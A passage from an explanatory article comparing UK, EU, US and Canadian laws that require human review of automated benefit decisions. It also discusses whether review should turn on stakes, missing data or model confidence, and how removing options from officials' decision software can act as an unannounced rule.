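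| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | high stakes and no meaningful human involvement | intervene if the person concerned asks |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | high stakes | oversee the system, with the power to override it |
| Memo M-25-21 (US) | high stakes | oversee the system and, where appropriate, review adverse results |
| Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada) | high stakes | make the final decision at the two highest impact levels |
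| Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act (US) | adverse result | verify the match before acting on it |

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them under a contract, with explicit consent, or where a law authorizes them with suitable safeguards. Its wording isn't limited to refusals. Britain's 2025 act relaxes the restriction for most kinds of data, so an agency may automate a significant decision if it tells the person and lets them comment, contest the result and get a human to intervene. The person therefore has to suspect a mistake and ask for a review.

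Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can understand a high-risk system's limits, resist automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Systems that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits are on the high-risk list. The requirement was due to apply to these systems from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to December 2, 2027. The act doesn't cover software that only follows rules people wrote, so a European version of Michigan's fraud system or Robodebt could fall outside it.

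M-25-21, a 2025 White House memo to federal agencies, applies its main safeguards when an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects rights or safety. Canada's directive grades each system from I to IV by its likely impact. Software may decide without a person at levels I and II, while a person makes every final decision at levels III and IV, regardless of how easy a particular case is or how poor its evidence is.

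The 1988 American matching law comes closest to dealing with weak evidence. When an agency compares sets of computer records, at least one of them federal, it generally can't cut a benefit based on the result until it has independently verified the information and given the person notice and time to respond. For income, it must confirm the amount, the period, and whether the person actually had the money for their own use. Those checks would have exposed the averaged earnings in Australia and the neighbor's R700 in South Africa. The law in effect adds a third outcome to yes and no, because an unverified match can't yet count against anyone. But The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article, argues that such protections are almost never enforced unless someone sues.

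One practical reason laws use stakes and adverse results as triggers for human review is that an outsider can see when an agency has stopped a benefit, but only the agency can see the model's confidence. A badly calibrated model may also report high confidence in its mistakes, so a duty to review "uncertain" cases would reward an agency for buying an overconfident model. Missing information is easier to check than confidence, because an inspector can see whether a field was blank when the agency made its decision. A legislature could therefore forbid adverse decisions that rest on a blank field without defining uncertainty.

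Triggers based on stakes can also catch harmless tools. In *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) give the example of software that notices a blank answer on an unemployment form and sends the claimant more questions. An office should follow up on an incomplete file this way, but a broad rule on AI in benefits could subject the software to the same procedures as software that denies claims. Martin and colleagues want safeguards to increase with a system's autonomy, and suggest that agencies regularly check a random sample of its outputs. They also warn against idealizing the alternative to AI. In 2022, nearly half of the denials in the US food assistance program SNAP were wrong or came without proper notice.

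### When the official's form has too few answers

Putting a person in charge doesn't guarantee a third outcome, because the person also works through software. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement used a tool that could recommend detaining or releasing people, then removed "release" from the possible recommendations. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) reports one study's estimate that this cut releases by half.

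Talbert argues that removing an option from officials' decision software can amount to a new rule, which American agencies must usually open to public comment before adopting. Without that step, a court may never learn that an option is missing, because the official record contains only the reasoning the software allowed. Talbert would limit the requirement to mandatory systems that affect protected interests, restrict lawful lines of reasoning and shape the record that courts review. Under that test, deleting "send back for more evidence" from a benefits official's screen could require public notice, even if a person still made every decision.
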